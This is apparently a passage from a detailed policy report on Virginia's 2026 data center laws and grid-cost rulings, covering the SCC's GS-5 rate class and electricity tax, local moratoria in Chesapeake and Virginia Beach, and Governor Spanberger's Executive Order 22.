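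Lawmakers again refused to let a state agency decide whether large data centers could go ahead. Thomas's HB 155 revived his 2025 proposal for SCC review of any new facility needing more than 25 MW. The commission would also have weighed effects on public health, and the developer would have needed energy storage, carbon-free generation or a plan to cut demand. Thomas said the state needed "an adult in the room." The bill and a Senate version failed, as Heckt reported in *General Assembly nixes bills that required data centers to get SCC certificate* (2026). SB 552, which would have required DEQ to review and enforce site assessments for large data centers, did not pass either.

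The measures Spanberger signed regulate parts of the process and leave approval with localities. The table covers four of them and excludes both the electricity tax that lawmakers later put in the budget and the laws on who pays for the grid.

| Law | Whom it binds | Timing | What it leaves to localities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site assessments (HB 153 and SB 94) | Localities, and through them developers of sites of 100 MW or more and their electric utilities | In force since July 2026 | Whether to approve the project, and whether to require studies beyond noise |
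| Backup generators (HB 507) | DEQ, and through it companies seeking air permits | Permit applications after July 2026 | Zoning decisions, but no say over the generator standard |
| Flexible power use (HB 284 and SB 371) | Two electric utilities | Programs due by 2029 | No new role |
| Waste heat (HB 323) | State Department of Energy | Report due in September 2026 | No new role |

### Site assessments for the largest projects

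The site assessment law closely resembles the bill Youngkin vetoed. The Code of Virginia's *§ 15.2-2209.5. Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) keeps the 100 MW threshold, the mandatory sound study and the utility's report on substations and transmission voltage, and it lets the locality decide whether to require studies of natural and historic resources. Whether a project meets the threshold depends on how much power the applicant, when it files, reasonably expects to need.

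The law contains no sound limit, and a locality can approve a project whatever the study finds. Local officials must use the results to check whether the project complies with their noise ordinance and fits their comprehensive plan, which guides long-term land use. This check may not help much with the constant hum that neighbors described to JLARC, since most of the noise they complained about was already within local limits. A locality that wants the study to protect residents will probably have to rewrite its noise ordinance first. The law adds paperwork to applications that developers already had to file and creates no new permit, although MultiState describes it as a new permit process.

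By-right projects are again exempt, as are expansions of less than 100 MW at approved sites. A developer could get approval for a 90 MW data center and later add another 90 MW without having to submit an assessment to the locality.

Senator Roem's SB 94 was much stronger when it was introduced. It would have let localities approve data centers only on land zoned or used for industry, according to *SB 94 (Roem)*, a bill summary from the Virginia section of the American Water Works Association. The Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee wrote a substitute, and the Senate passed the bill 21 to 18. Thomas's HB 153, which was about assessments from the start, passed the House more easily, 90 to 7.

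Both bills were still in conference in mid-March, according to *Circuit board* (2026), a data center policy update from the law firm DLA Piper. The new section is listed in the Code as coming from chapters 567 and 568 of that year's laws and contains no industrial land requirement, so SB 94 in its final form is the site assessment law. Roem told the Senate that it was "the bare minimum" and that lawmakers should strengthen it, according to the Royal Examiner's *Data Center Bills Dominated This Year’s General Assembly. Here’s What Passed* (2026).

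Summaries also disagree about when the law took effect. An earlier version would have taken effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The section in the Code has no such date, and the state's online copy included the section by July 12, 2026, so the law almost certainly took effect on July 1 with most of the year's other laws.

A Christopher Newport University poll from early 2026, reported by Cardinal News, suggests that the public would have accepted stricter rules. In the poll, 81 percent of Virginians wanted a law requiring noise studies for data centers near homes or schools, and 69 percent wanted to ban data centers within a mile of a national park, state park or historic site. The legislature required the studies only for the largest projects that need zoning approval, and it did not pass the ban. The published results do not include a question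 about a moratorium.

### Cleaner backup generators

HB 507, from Delegate John McAuliff, requires DEQ to deny air permits for data center generators that don't meet the Tier 4 standard or an environmental equivalent if the company applies after July 2026, the Royal Examiner reports. Tier 4 is the strictest federal emission standard for these diesel engines. It allows far less soot and nitrogen oxide than Tier 2, the standard for the generators most Virginia data centers use. Spanberger had signed the bill by early May, according to the conservation network.

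Cardinal News reported that McAuliff's original bill would have required data centers to use stored energy for emergency backup, and would have let them run generators that emit carbon dioxide for only two hours after the storage ran out. This could have forced companies to install very large batteries. The final law lets them keep relying on diesel, as long as new engines are cleaner.

The law does not apply to the more than 9,000 backup generators already at Virginia's data centers, so people who live near existing clusters will see little change. It matters more for new campuses, especially during a long blackout, when hundreds of generators might run at once. Two related bills each passed one chamber and were then carried over, according to MultiState. Roem's SB 336 would have the SCC evaluate the effect of limiting Tier 2 generators in favor of Tier 4, and HB 1502 would require a one-year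 study of the pollution from backup generators.

### Water and energy reporting

Published accounts conflict on what each water bill requires. The Royal Examiner reports that SB 553, from Senator Kannan Srinivasan, requires water utilities to publish a monthly or quarterly estimate of the total water they supply to data centers, as far as they can do so without raising rates. MultiState attributes a similar duty to HB 496 and says SB 553 requires proposed industrial facilities, including data centers, to estimate their yearly water use when they seek a rezoning or special use permit.

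MultiState seems to have switched the two. Delegate Liz Guzman's HB 496 originally required new data centers to disclose their expected water use and banned nondisclosure agreements that would keep the figures secret. Srinivasan said his bill would let people compare data centers with other commercial and industrial users, which fits reports from utilities better than estimates for single projects.

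Under the bills, utilities' totals would show the public how much of a community's water goes to data centers, but would not identify individual buildings. Developers' estimates would inform a board before it votes, though the board could still approve a project that uses a lot of water. It is unclear whether either bill became law. MultiState reports that both passed the legislature, but the conservation network's May list, which marks seven other bills as signed, gives no outcome for SB 553 and omits HB 496.

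The session produced no comparable rule for electricity. HB 591, from Delegate Simonds, would have called for reporting on energy and water use as part of a broader state policy on data centers, but it was carried over to 2027. HB 284 and SB 371 create voluntary programs under which customers that need at least 25 MW could cut their demand when the grid is under strain. Other customers will not pay for the programs' incentives. JLARC had recommended requiring large data centers to take part, and Youngkin vetoed a study of the idea in 2025.

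Shin did get one bill on power demand, HB 892, into law. It requires an investigation of utilities' demand forecasts so that customers don't pay for power plants and lines built for data centers that never open. Like her moratorium bill, it responds to a queue in which many projects may be speculative, but it doesn't stop localities from approving more of them.

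## The electricity tax and the rulings on grid costs, November 2025 to August 2026

Three decisions dealt with who pays for the power plants and lines that data centers need, a question that the data center laws Spanberger signed in 2026 did little to settle. In November 2025 the SCC created a separate rate class for Dominion's largest customers. In June 2026 the legislature taxed the electricity that data centers use, and in July the SCC ordered Dominion to charge them for substations and lines that serve nobody else. None of these decisions limits how many data centers a locality can approve.

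### How the cost reaches household bills

Dominion pools most of its costs instead of billing each customer for the equipment that serves it. It divides the pooled costs among classes of customers, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users, using formulas that the SCC approves. JLARC expected data centers to raise other customers' bills even under fair formulas.

Households pay for high-voltage lines through Rider T-1, a charge that the SCC adjusts every year. Each customer class's share of the cost depends on its share of demand during the peak hour of each of 12 months. Until 2026, the cost of a line that Dominion built for one data center went into the same pool as the cost of the rest of the grid. The data center's demand raised its own class's share, but households still paid for part of the line. Dominion asked to recover about $1.5 billion through the rider in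 2026, according to Utility Dive.

Substations and power plants add to customers' bills before a data center uses much electricity. A substation takes several years to build, and Dominion charges customers for the financing during construction, plus a return on its investment. Joe Reid, a lawyer for Dominion, told state senators that all customers were paying those financing costs, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Legislature Bucks Governor’s Amendments to Dominion-Backed Bill*. Power plants take even longer to build, so Dominion has to start building them based on a forecast.

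Prices also rise through PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants for being available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. If demand grows faster than companies build plants, the price goes up for every buyer, including those whose use hasn't changed. Inside Climate News reports that the price rose from about $28 in 2023 to $329 in 2025, adding to an increase of 1.5 to 5 percent in all customers' bills. The article gives these prices per megawatt-hour, but PJM sets them per megawatt-day. 100 MW of capacity costs about $1 million a year at the lower price and $12 million at the higher one. Dominion's own plants reduce the effect of these prices, but they don't cover all its customers' needs, so it has to buy the rest.

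### A separate rate class for the largest customers

The SCC created the new class, GS-5, in a case that set Dominion's base rates for 2026 and 2027. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025), dated November 25, let Dominion collect about $566 million more in 2026 and another $210 million in 2027, roughly two-thirds of what it had requested. The monthly bill for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, about $150 in July 2025, would rise by $11.24 in 2026 and a further $2.36 in 2027.

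Many residents had told the commission that the increase would mainly subsidize data centers. A cost study in the case partly supports this. In 2024, Dominion earned a 6.28 percent return on its investment in serving the customers who would make up GS-5, less than for any other class except outdoor lighting. Its return from them on transmission alone was 3.01 percent. Dominion earned more than 20 percent, both overall and on transmission, from the other customers in their old class, GS-4.

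These figures are hard to reconcile with JLARC's finding that data centers were paying their share in 2024. Part of the difference may arise because the study divided transmission costs by a different method from the one used to set transmission rates. Because of the low returns, the commission ordered Dominion to propose new ways of dividing those costs in its next transmission case.

GS-5 covers customers that need at least 25 MW at one site and have a load factor (average use divided by peak use) of at least 75 percent. Data centers have high load factors because their computers run day and night, but a factory with the same pattern of use would also belong in the class. Data centers that need less than 25 MW are excluded. Dominion's average data center customer needed 13 MW in 2013, while a typical one now needs 300 MW, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New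 Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers*.

| GS-5 term | Rule | Effect on a customer that contracts for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission and distribution charges | Minimum of 85 percent of contracted demand | Pays for at least 85 MW |
| Generation charge | Minimum of 60 percent of contracted demand | Pays for at least 60 MW |
| Contract | 14 years, including up to four years to reach full demand | Owes the remaining minimum charges if it leaves early |
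| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, with up to 70 percent off for good credit | Puts up $45 million to $150 million, which Dominion releases over 14 years |
| Reducing demand | 20 percent free, and another 30 percent if a different customer takes it over, each with 36 months' notice | Can drop to 80 MW, or to 50 MW if someone takes the rest |

The class takes effect on January 1, 2027. The minimum charges will also apply to existing customers that meet the size test, except those that were taking service before 2016. The 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to new customers that sign an electric service agreement on or after the start date. Most projects in Dominion's queue had not reached such an agreement by the end of October 2026 and could still be subject to both requirements, but developers that signed before the end of the year would avoid them.

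GS-5 mainly protects other customers if data centers use far less power than they requested or close early. It does much less about the problem in JLARC's bill forecasts, where the data centers do open and the whole system becomes more expensive. The commission postponed that question for power plants until Dominion's next rate review, in 2027. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which had wanted 20-year contracts, said the delay meant no real relief on electric bills anytime soon.

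The commission did limit one cost right away by leaving some of Dominion's planned data center spending out of the new rates, because some of the projects might not go ahead in those two years. Inside Climate News reports a reduction of $853 million out of $1.5 billion. Dominion can recover the extra cost later if it builds more than the commission expected. The commission also told Dominion to file its rules for connecting large customers, so that other parties could challenge them in a public case.

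### The sales tax exemption and the electricity tax

The fight in the 2026 budget negotiations was over the sales tax exemption on data center equipment. Some proposals would have repealed it, according to *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), an analysis by Williams Mullen, a law firm with a data center practice. Inside Climate News described a tense impasse in the spring among Spanberger, the industry and Senator Louise Lucas, the Senate's president pro tempore.

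Lawmakers approved a budget in a special session on June 22, and Spanberger signed it on June 30, the last day of the fiscal year. The state kept the exemption and would instead collect a temporary tax on the electricity that data centers use, a tax that Spanberger said she had proposed that spring (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Spanberger Signs Legislation to Address High Energy Costs & Rejoin RGGI*, 2026).

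The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the section of the budget that created the tax, sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026, until July 1, 2028. A data center drawing a steady 100 MW would owe about $9.6 million a year. The tax applies whether the electricity comes from a utility, a competing supplier or the company's own generators, with no exception for wind or solar power. If several companies share a data center, whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax. In a colocation building that will often be the landlord, who may try to pass it on to tenants.

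The tax doesn't cover facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications services. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, infers from this in *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* that the main target is AI. But the definition covers any other facility that mainly stores and processes data, including those used for ordinary cloud computing and corporate records.

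The state can keep up to $600 million a year for its general fund. Anything above that, minus the SCC's costs of running the tax, goes back to the companies the following year in proportion to what they paid. Greenberg Traurig gives an example in which the state collects $650 million and returns $50 million. An operator with 1 percent of the taxed use would pay $6.5 million and get back $500,000, or slightly less after the SCC's costs.

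At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax reaches its $600 million cap when data centers use about 54.5 TWh in a year, a constant load of roughly 6,200 MW. JLARC put the industry's demand at about 5,050 MW in 2024, so collections could plausibly reach the cap while the tax is in force. After that, additional data centers add no revenue from the tax, and the average tax per kilowatt-hour falls.

Greenberg Traurig concludes that the tax is meant to balance the budget, not to discourage data centers. The cap and the end date make that reading convincing. Spanberger has presented the tax as part of making data centers pay their fair share for energy, but the revenue goes to the general fund and doesn't pay for power lines or lower electric bills. Even at the cap, the tax would raise less than the $683 million that the exemption cost the state in fiscal 2023.

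The budget also limits how data centers can use water for cooling, which the reporting bills from the regular session did not. New data centers in the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area that apply for an air permit after January 1, 2027, must use air cooling, a closed-loop system, or only recycled water and stormwater. DEQ has until July 2027 to set criteria for identifying other places where evaporation from cooling could harm the water supply.

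### Who pays for a line to one data center

Lawmakers also tried to change how Dominion divides its costs. Lucas's bill, SB 253, would have shifted capacity and substation financing costs onto data centers. The SCC estimated that this would save a typical household $5.52 a month and raise data centers' bills by 15 percent, according to Inside Climate News. The bill would also have extended a Dominion program to bury local power lines, which would have cost the household $4.88 a month, offsetting most of the saving.

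Spanberger proposed replacing the cost shift with a broader instruction. Lawmakers agreed, and the amended bill directed the SCC to take "all steps necessary" to keep households from paying generation and distribution costs for data centers, Inside Climate News reported. But lawmakers rejected her proposed limits on the line-burying program. She would have had to act on SB 253 before June 30, and it is not among the energy bills she signed that day.

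Senator Perry's SB 339 also dealt with transmission. It would have required the SCC to decide by January 2027 whether Dominion's and Appalachian Power's other customers were unreasonably subsidizing transmission for customers with contracts for 25 MW or more. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 339* (2026), the version that passed the Senate, would have required the commission to keep the cost of lines built mainly for large customers off other customers' bills as far as possible. A second review, of Dominion's generation and distribution costs, would have followed by January 2028.

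The Senate passed SB 339 by 40 to 0 on February 17. A House committee carried it over to 2027 by voice vote on March 5, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *SB339* (2026), which shows no later action. That summer, the SCC addressed part of the same question without the bill, in the transmission case it had planned the previous November.

Spanberger's chief energy officer, Josephus Allmond, intervened in that case on July 9, an unusual step for a governor's office. The administration wanted a "but for" test, under which a data center would pay for any line that Dominion would not have built without it. It also wanted the payment to be mandatory and up front, to keep the cost out of the shared pool. The SCC's staff and the Piedmont Environmental Council supported the same test, according to news reports collected in *Governor Spanberger Calls on Data Centers to Pay for New Transmission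 Infrastructure* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2026). A group of Democratic lawmakers sent a letter of support.

At the hearing on July 14, SCC attorney Andrew Major said there was "a glaring cross-class subsidization" that benefited new large customers whatever formula the commission chose (DiGangi, 2026, *Virginia SCC weighs Dominion data center transmission cost allocation*). Google and Amazon offered voluntary payments. Amazon argued that developers should be able to pay for their own equipment in return for a faster connection. Dominion and the technology companies wanted the commission to wait and see how GS-5 worked.

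The commission sided mostly with the governor on July 31. It ordered Dominion to write a policy that makes large customers pay for "direct connect" facilities, the substations and lines that link a data center to the main transmission system. Customers would pay up front whatever their regular transmission charges would not cover, according to Aton (2026), in *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*. For example, if a substation and its line cost $50 million and those charges would cover $30 million, the developer would pay the other $20 million up front.

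The policy was not ready in August. Dominion had 90 days, until late October, to file a proposal, which the SCC would then review in a new case. The policy will apply only to new and expanding customers, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. Spanberger said the order would save Virginians hundreds of millions of dollars, but her office did not calculate the savings per household, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia orders data centers to pay for new transmission infrastructure*.

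The only figure for household bills comes from another part of the order. The commission adjusted the formula behind Rider T-1 so that large customers carried more of the cost, which cut that year's increase for a typical household from $2.90 a month to 94 cents, Utility Dive reports.

The order doesn't change who pays for most of the shared system. A cluster of data centers can require stronger lines many miles away that also serve other customers, and the commission wanted "a more deliberate approach" before deciding who should pay for those. It may use the new case to add some of the cost to the up-front payments or charge it to the whole GS-5 class. SB 339 would have gone further by presuming that large customers were responsible for any "supplemental" project meant to serve them. Supplemental projects are a category of transmission work in PJM's planning that can extend well beyond a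 single connection.

Lines the SCC has already approved, including the Germanna line in Culpeper County, also stay in the shared pool, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026). The order also doesn't cover new gas plants or the higher price of power at peak times. The state can't fix all of this alone, because PJM runs the capacity market and federal regulators oversee interstate transmission. Spanberger has joined other governors in pressing PJM to make data centers pay for new capacity, according to a July 2026 press release from her office.

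### Why neither side was satisfied

The Piedmont Environmental Council called the July order a great first step and, in the same message to supporters, repeated its call for a statewide pause. It wants legislators to use the pause to write a plan covering electric bills, transmission lines, air, water and noise. Charging a developer for a substation doesn't change how close the substation is to homes. It also doesn't stop companies that can afford the charge from building, and the largest developers are among the richest companies in the world.

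Supporters of a pause also have reason to doubt that bills will stop rising. Dominion's October 2026 long-term plan projects that electric bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years as data center demand grows, according to *Data center demand surges* (Locke, 2026). The figure presumably refers to monthly bills. A pause would not move the cost of approved lines onto data centers, but it could reduce how much more Dominion has to build.

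A new 100 MW data center could owe nearly $10 million a year in electricity tax, put up tens of millions of dollars in collateral and pay in advance for its substation. Under GS-5, most new customers that buy their power from another supplier must still pay Dominion's minimum generation charge. The SCC reasoned that Dominion has to have plants ready in case these customers come back, but for the customers it means paying for generation they don't use. Williams Mullen warns that the tax alone could affect decisions about whether to expand in Virginia.

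The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, says its members are committed to paying the full cost of their energy. It has objected mostly to who sets the charges and how. Nicole Riley, who represents the group in Virginia, opposed SB 253 because it bypassed the usual process for setting rates, and said companies could build and pay for substations themselves. After the July order, she called the SCC the "proper entity to allocate costs in a fair manner."

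Microsoft was less accepting of the order and in September kept open the option of challenging it, with formal appeals due by a November deadline, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*. Still, the companies kept the sales tax exemption, which saved them more in fiscal 2023 than the new tax can cost them in a year.

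## Local pauses and the governor's order, August and September 2026

In the summer of 2026, while the state was settling who pays for the grid, several localities paused data center approvals. Suffolk, in Hampton Roads, voted in June not to consider applications until its planners had finished writing rules for the industry, according to *Suffolk to temporarily ban data centers* (McNamara, 2026). Front Royal adopted a pause the same month, followed by Chesapeake in July and Virginia Beach in August. Localities have little clear authority to impose these pauses, so some might not survive a lawsuit.

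### What a locality can pause on its own

Virginia courts apply Dillon's Rule, under which a locality has only the powers that the state legislature expressly grants it, those that the grant clearly implies, and those it can't function without. If there is reasonable doubt about whether a locality has a power, the courts decide that it doesn't.

The Supreme Court of Virginia applied the rule to a moratorium in Board of Supervisors v. Horne (1975). Fairfax County had stopped accepting most site plans and preliminary subdivision plats (drawings that divide land into lots) while it revised its plans for growth. The court held that the county had no authority to do this because state law required localities to act on these applications within a set time and did not authorize them to suspend the process.

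Horne concerned approvals that a locality must grant when the application meets the rules. Localities have more discretion over rezonings and special use permits, which elected officials may refuse. State law gives a board up to 12 months to decide a rezoning, or longer if the applicant agrees, so a board can put off a vote for most of a year within the deadline. It can also rewrite the zoning ordinance so that data centers are no longer allowed by right. The ruling doesn't limit the General Assembly, which set the deadlines and can suspend them. Shin's HB 1515 would have stopped site plan approvals across the state, similar to the halt that Fairfax lacked the power to impose on its own.

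Loudoun County's attorney, Leo Rogers, gave his board similar advice in July, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable. Rogers said that moratoria are legal in Virginia only in narrow circumstances, citing Virginia Beach, which once delayed building permits during a water crisis. He also warned that a pause probably could not cover by-right applications, which staff approve without a board vote. The supervisors still voted 6 to 1 on July 22 to have staff study a pause on all data center applications, including those for substations, until the county finishes its new zoning standards in spring 2027. A pause in Loudoun would affect more projects than one anywhere else in Virginia.

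Other localities took the legally safer route of amending their zoning, which they clearly have the power to do. Frederick and Prince William counties told their staffs to draft amendments that would end by-right approval of data centers, and Prince William's would do so even in the overlay district it had created to attract them. Compute Law Blog, an unsigned legal site, concludes that Virginia counties cannot enact moratoria at all and that most of the recent tightening has come through such amendments. Under these amendments, a board can still approve projects one at a time, and a developer with an approved site plan can usually still build.

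Maryland counties have broader powers under home rule, and some have used them. Montgomery County paused new permit applications for six months by executive order in June. Prince George's County, across the Potomac from Fairfax, adopted a two-year moratorium in early July.

### Chesapeake's two votes

Chesapeake used both methods. In June 2025 its city council rejected a 350,000-square-foot data center near the Etheridge neighborhood, and city staff and the planning commission then spent months drafting standards, according to The Daily Signal's *Chesapeake Delays Data Center Applications* (2026). In July 2026 the commission recommended allowing data centers only in industrial districts, with rules on setbacks, noise, water use and landscaping. The council put off a decision on those rules and stopped considering applications for eight months to do research, hear from residents and write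 a policy, as Nelson (2026) reported in *Chesapeake City Council approves 8-month hold on data center applications*.

The July pause on land-use applications left a large gap. Data centers were still allowed by right in the city's office and institutional districts and in some business and industrial districts, according to WTKR's *Chesapeake city council unanimously approves data center zoning ordinance*. Developers there did not need the council's permission, so the pause did not affect them.

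On August 18, the council voted 9 to 0 to amend the zoning ordinance. City planners had proposed allowing data centers in industrial areas, with the council's approval, and in a zone around Fentress Airfield. Nearly 40 people spoke against the proposal, mostly because they thought it was too weak. Council member Amanda Newins then offered the stricter version that passed. It removed the airfield zone, ended by-right approval throughout the city and barred data centers from using groundwater. The council left setback distances and noise limits for later.

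After the vote, every new data center in Chesapeake needed a permit from the council, and the council was not considering applications. Together the two measures come close to a full moratorium on new projects. They also look fairly strong legally, because the eight-month pause now mainly delays decisions the council is free to make either way, and it is shorter than the year state law allows for a rezoning. A developer could still argue that a city must at least accept an application and start work on it.

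Praetorian Fund, an investor whose holdings include a data center company, may have reason to test this. A week before the vote, it said it had bought a 4,000-acre tract in southeastern Chesapeake, but it has not announced its plans. Cox and Doucette report that the council added the groundwater rule because of concerns about the tract, which has no connection to public utilities. They also report that city officials confirmed the pause applies there.

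### Virginia Beach's pause

In June 2026, Virginia Beach Mayor Bobby Dyer announced that the city council had unanimously agreed not to "entertain any data centers" in the city, according to WTKR's *Virginia Beach City Council unanimously rejects future data centers*. The agreement did not change the zoning ordinance, which doesn't define data centers. Planning commission chair John Coston had warned the council in May that companies could build them by right in industrial districts. In October, residents marched in the city for a statewide pause on data centers.

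On August 18, the same day as Chesapeake's vote, the Virginia Beach council voted unanimously to stop considering permits for new data centers. The pause lasts 12 months or until the city addresses data centers in its zoning, whichever comes first. Officials gave no date for the zoning change. They have discussed defining data centers and requiring a conditional use permit, which would give the council a vote on each project.

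Council member Joash Schulman said the pause would give the city time to avoid undesirable outcomes, "especially by-right outcomes," that might take it by surprise. But by-right projects are the ones the pause is least certain to stop, because Virginia Beach, unlike Chesapeake, did not take data centers off the by-right list. If a company submitted a site plan that met the rules for an industrial district, the city would have to defend much the same kind of delay that the court struck down in Horne. The question may never come up, because a developer would have to sue, and the case could easily outlast the pause.

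Undersea internet cables come ashore in Virginia Beach, and the city also wants to keep the data centers that connect them to networks on land. The week before the vote, the city's development authority agreed to sell nine acres to Globalinx, a company that runs one of these centers, for a later phase of its expansion. Cox and Doucette report that the pause is not expected to affect existing businesses. The new zoning will therefore have to distinguish these data centers from hyperscale campuses, probably by size or power use.

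Neither city appears to have adopted final rules by early December. In mid-October Virginia Beach was still on pause until it could define and regulate data centers, according to *Leaders need to ask detailed questions when data centers want to move in* (Doucette, 2026). Chesapeake's eight-month pause runs until about March 2027, and Virginia Beach's one-year pause runs until August 2027. If the legislature passes a statewide pause that starts in July, Chesapeake's will probably have ended months earlier, but the city's ban on by-right projects will remain unless the council repeals it.

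Chesapeake has paused data center approvals, but Newport News recently broke ground on a data center at Jefferson Lab, a federal physics laboratory, according to WTKR's *Hampton Roads cities are taking very different approaches*. In its statement *Chesapeake Pauses Data Center Approvals Amid Growing Calls for Virginia Statewide Moratorium*, the climate group CCAN Action Fund called Chesapeake's July vote a model for other localities and for state lawmakers. It also urged the city to reject rules that would let data centers burn diesel or gas on site. Banning this would be stricter than the state's new generator law.

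### Google's campus near Roanoke

Local pauses depend on the support of local officials. In Botetourt County, the board of supervisors has supported Google's planned campus despite complaints from residents, some of whom wrote to the House in support of HB 1515.

The Carvins Cove reservoir, one of their concerns, supplies the city of Roanoke, but Roanoke's council has no vote on how Botetourt uses its land. A council pause on data centers inside the city would not affect Google's campus. In November 2026 the council instead added a two-year moratorium to its list of requests to state lawmakers, as Verrelli (2026) reported in *Two-year data center moratorium is needed*. Vice Mayor Terry McGuire said a pause would be "prudent" after such rapid expansion.

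Roanoke's request doesn't bind the legislature, but it is a better argument for a statewide pause than anything that happened in Chesapeake. Chesapeake's council had most of the power it needed to protect its own residents, but Roanoke's doesn't, because a data center can affect water supplies, air and electric bills outside the locality that approves and taxes it. The same argument can support a narrower remedy, such as a state limit on water use or a requirement that neighboring localities have a say.

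A state moratorium might also come too late to help opponents stop the Google campus, depending on which approvals Google still needed when the pause began.

### Spanberger's case against bans

Governor Spanberger had rejected the idea of a ban before the August votes. In early July, days after signing the budget with the new electricity tax, she told Politico that bans were "walking away from the table." The Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026) reports that she called the industry critical to Virginia's economy and to the country's lead in technology, and said the budget made companies pay their fair share without driving them away.

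Her phrase implies that the state gets more by setting terms for companies that want to build than by turning them away. Some evidence supports this, since the state had just won a tax from the industry and would soon win up-front payments for some grid connections. Groups such as the Piedmont Environmental Council disagree mostly about timing. They want the state to write its terms before resuming approvals, because new rules seldom apply to data centers that already have approval.

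In August, state senators asked Governor Spanberger to call a special session on data centers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Navigating Virginia’s Data Center Boom*. Senator Glen Sturtevant, a Republican from the Richmond suburbs, wanted a moratorium, and Senator Lucas, who had fought over the sales tax exemption that spring, was open to one.

### What the September order does

On September 18, Spanberger signed Executive Order 22 and announced a wider plan, the Virginia Data Center Accountability Framework. She called it the nation's toughest plan to hold data centers accountable (Calabrese, 2026, *Virginia introduces new AI data center regulations*). The order put parts of the framework into effect, while others need legislation from the General Assembly (Gatz, 2026, *Spanberger Unveils Sweeping Virginia Data Center Rules, AI Task Force*).

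The Virginia Governor's Office's *Executive Order 22 (2026)* sets out five "essential pillars" that companies "must meet to do business in the Commonwealth." They cover openness with communities, the environment, electric bills, clean energy and jobs. The wording under each pillar is much softer. For example, developers "should engage early, openly, and in good faith," and projects "should meet high standards" for air, water and noise. The pillars set no decibel limit, minimum distance or cap on water use, and a company that ignored them would not break any law.

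This is partly because the governor can use an executive order to direct state agencies, but not to rewrite zoning law or give orders to a county board. The SCC is also independent of her. In the order, she therefore puts her chief energy officer in charge of carrying out the framework and tells executive agencies to help.

All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the order's directives, drawing partly on reporting by the Roanoke television station WSLS. The table combines that account with the order's text and the governor's proposals to lawmakers.

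| Measure | When it applies | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies may not sign new secrecy agreements about data center projects | At once | Agreements that localities sign |
| No state help with preparing sites or speeding up permits for new data centers of 25 MW or more | At once | Existing approvals, and ordinary permits |
| Planning toolkit for localities | Due within 120 days | Local decisions, since the toolkit is advice |
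| Noise rules, a review of backup generators, and criteria for areas short of cooling water | After agencies finish the work | Current operations, until new rules take effect |
| Ban on secrecy agreements between localities and developers | Only if the General Assembly passes it | Depends on the bill |
| End of by-right approval above 25 MW | Only if the General Assembly passes it | Smaller data centers, and a locality's freedom to approve larger ones |

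The clearest immediate change is that state agencies can no longer sign nondisclosure agreements that hide important information about public incentives, demand for resources or effects on a community. In a nondisclosure agreement, officials promise a developer not to reveal certain facts about a project, often including the company's name and how much water or power it will need.

But localities make most decisions about where data centers go. Of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, 25 had signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*, which cites research by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby. John Fishwick, a former U.S. attorney, told WSLS that the state ban was significant but did not bind local governments. A county board can still negotiate with a company in secret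 for months and hold its first public hearing when the deal is nearly done.

The 25 MW rule covers nearly every new project, because new data centers are usually far larger. These projects lose access to expedited state permitting and to the Virginia Business Ready Sites Program, which helps prepare land for industry. JLARC had wanted data center sites to qualify for such grants. The rule removes state help but doesn't block projects. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a campus can probably pay to grade the land. If it must wait years for power, a slower state permit may not delay its opening.

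The toolkit could be more useful to small counties that have never reviewed a data center. The order requires it to include model questions for developers about electricity, water, generators, noise and traffic; advice on landscaping and buffers; and model community-benefit agreements, in which a developer promises money or services to the surrounding area. The toolkit is due on January 16, 2027, three days after the legislative session opens, and localities don't have to use any of it.

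The order's instructions to agencies could eventually lead to binding limits. A state noise standard would set the limit that the 2026 site assessment law lacks. The generator review is to count the generators in each area and examine how long they run and their combined effect on air quality. The review could matter for people near existing generators, which the new emission standard doesn't cover. The cooling-water criteria seem to add little, since the June budget already ordered similar work. All Virginia News reports that the state energy department is responsible for the criteria, while the budget assigns the work to DEQ.

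The second part of the order, on AI itself, sets up a task force to respond to risks such as job losses, misuse of personal data and cyberattacks. It criticizes the federal government for letting companies "rush forward" with more capable models, and notes that some companies and their employees want rules to slow development. But the order deals with AI and data centers under separate headings, and Spanberger did not propose limiting data centers to slow AI.

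### What still needs a vote

Spanberger's most important proposals require legislation. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026) reports that her legislative package would bar localities from signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. The package would reportedly also end by-right approval for data centers above 25 MW.

If lawmakers passed the by-right proposal, almost any large new data center in the state would need a vote of elected officials. A project like the one near the humane society in Hanover County would get a public hearing, and Virginia Beach would no longer need a legally doubtful pause to get one. Chesapeake has already made roughly the same change for projects of every size, while the proposal would cover only the largest ones, statewide. More projects would also need site assessments, because the 2026 law exempts by-right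 projects.

The proposal would not reduce the number of data centers in a county whose board wants them. Botetourt's supervisors could still approve Google's campus after a hearing. The proposal therefore fits Spanberger's view that local leaders should make these decisions, but it doesn't help people in Roanoke who object to what neighboring counties decide.

A law would also last longer than an order. Executive Order 22 rescinded two of Youngkin's orders on AI, and the next governor could rescind it too. Virginia governors can't serve two terms in a row, so Spanberger will leave office in January 2030. Her office plans to put parts of the framework into law in the 2027 session.

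### Pennsylvania's stricter order

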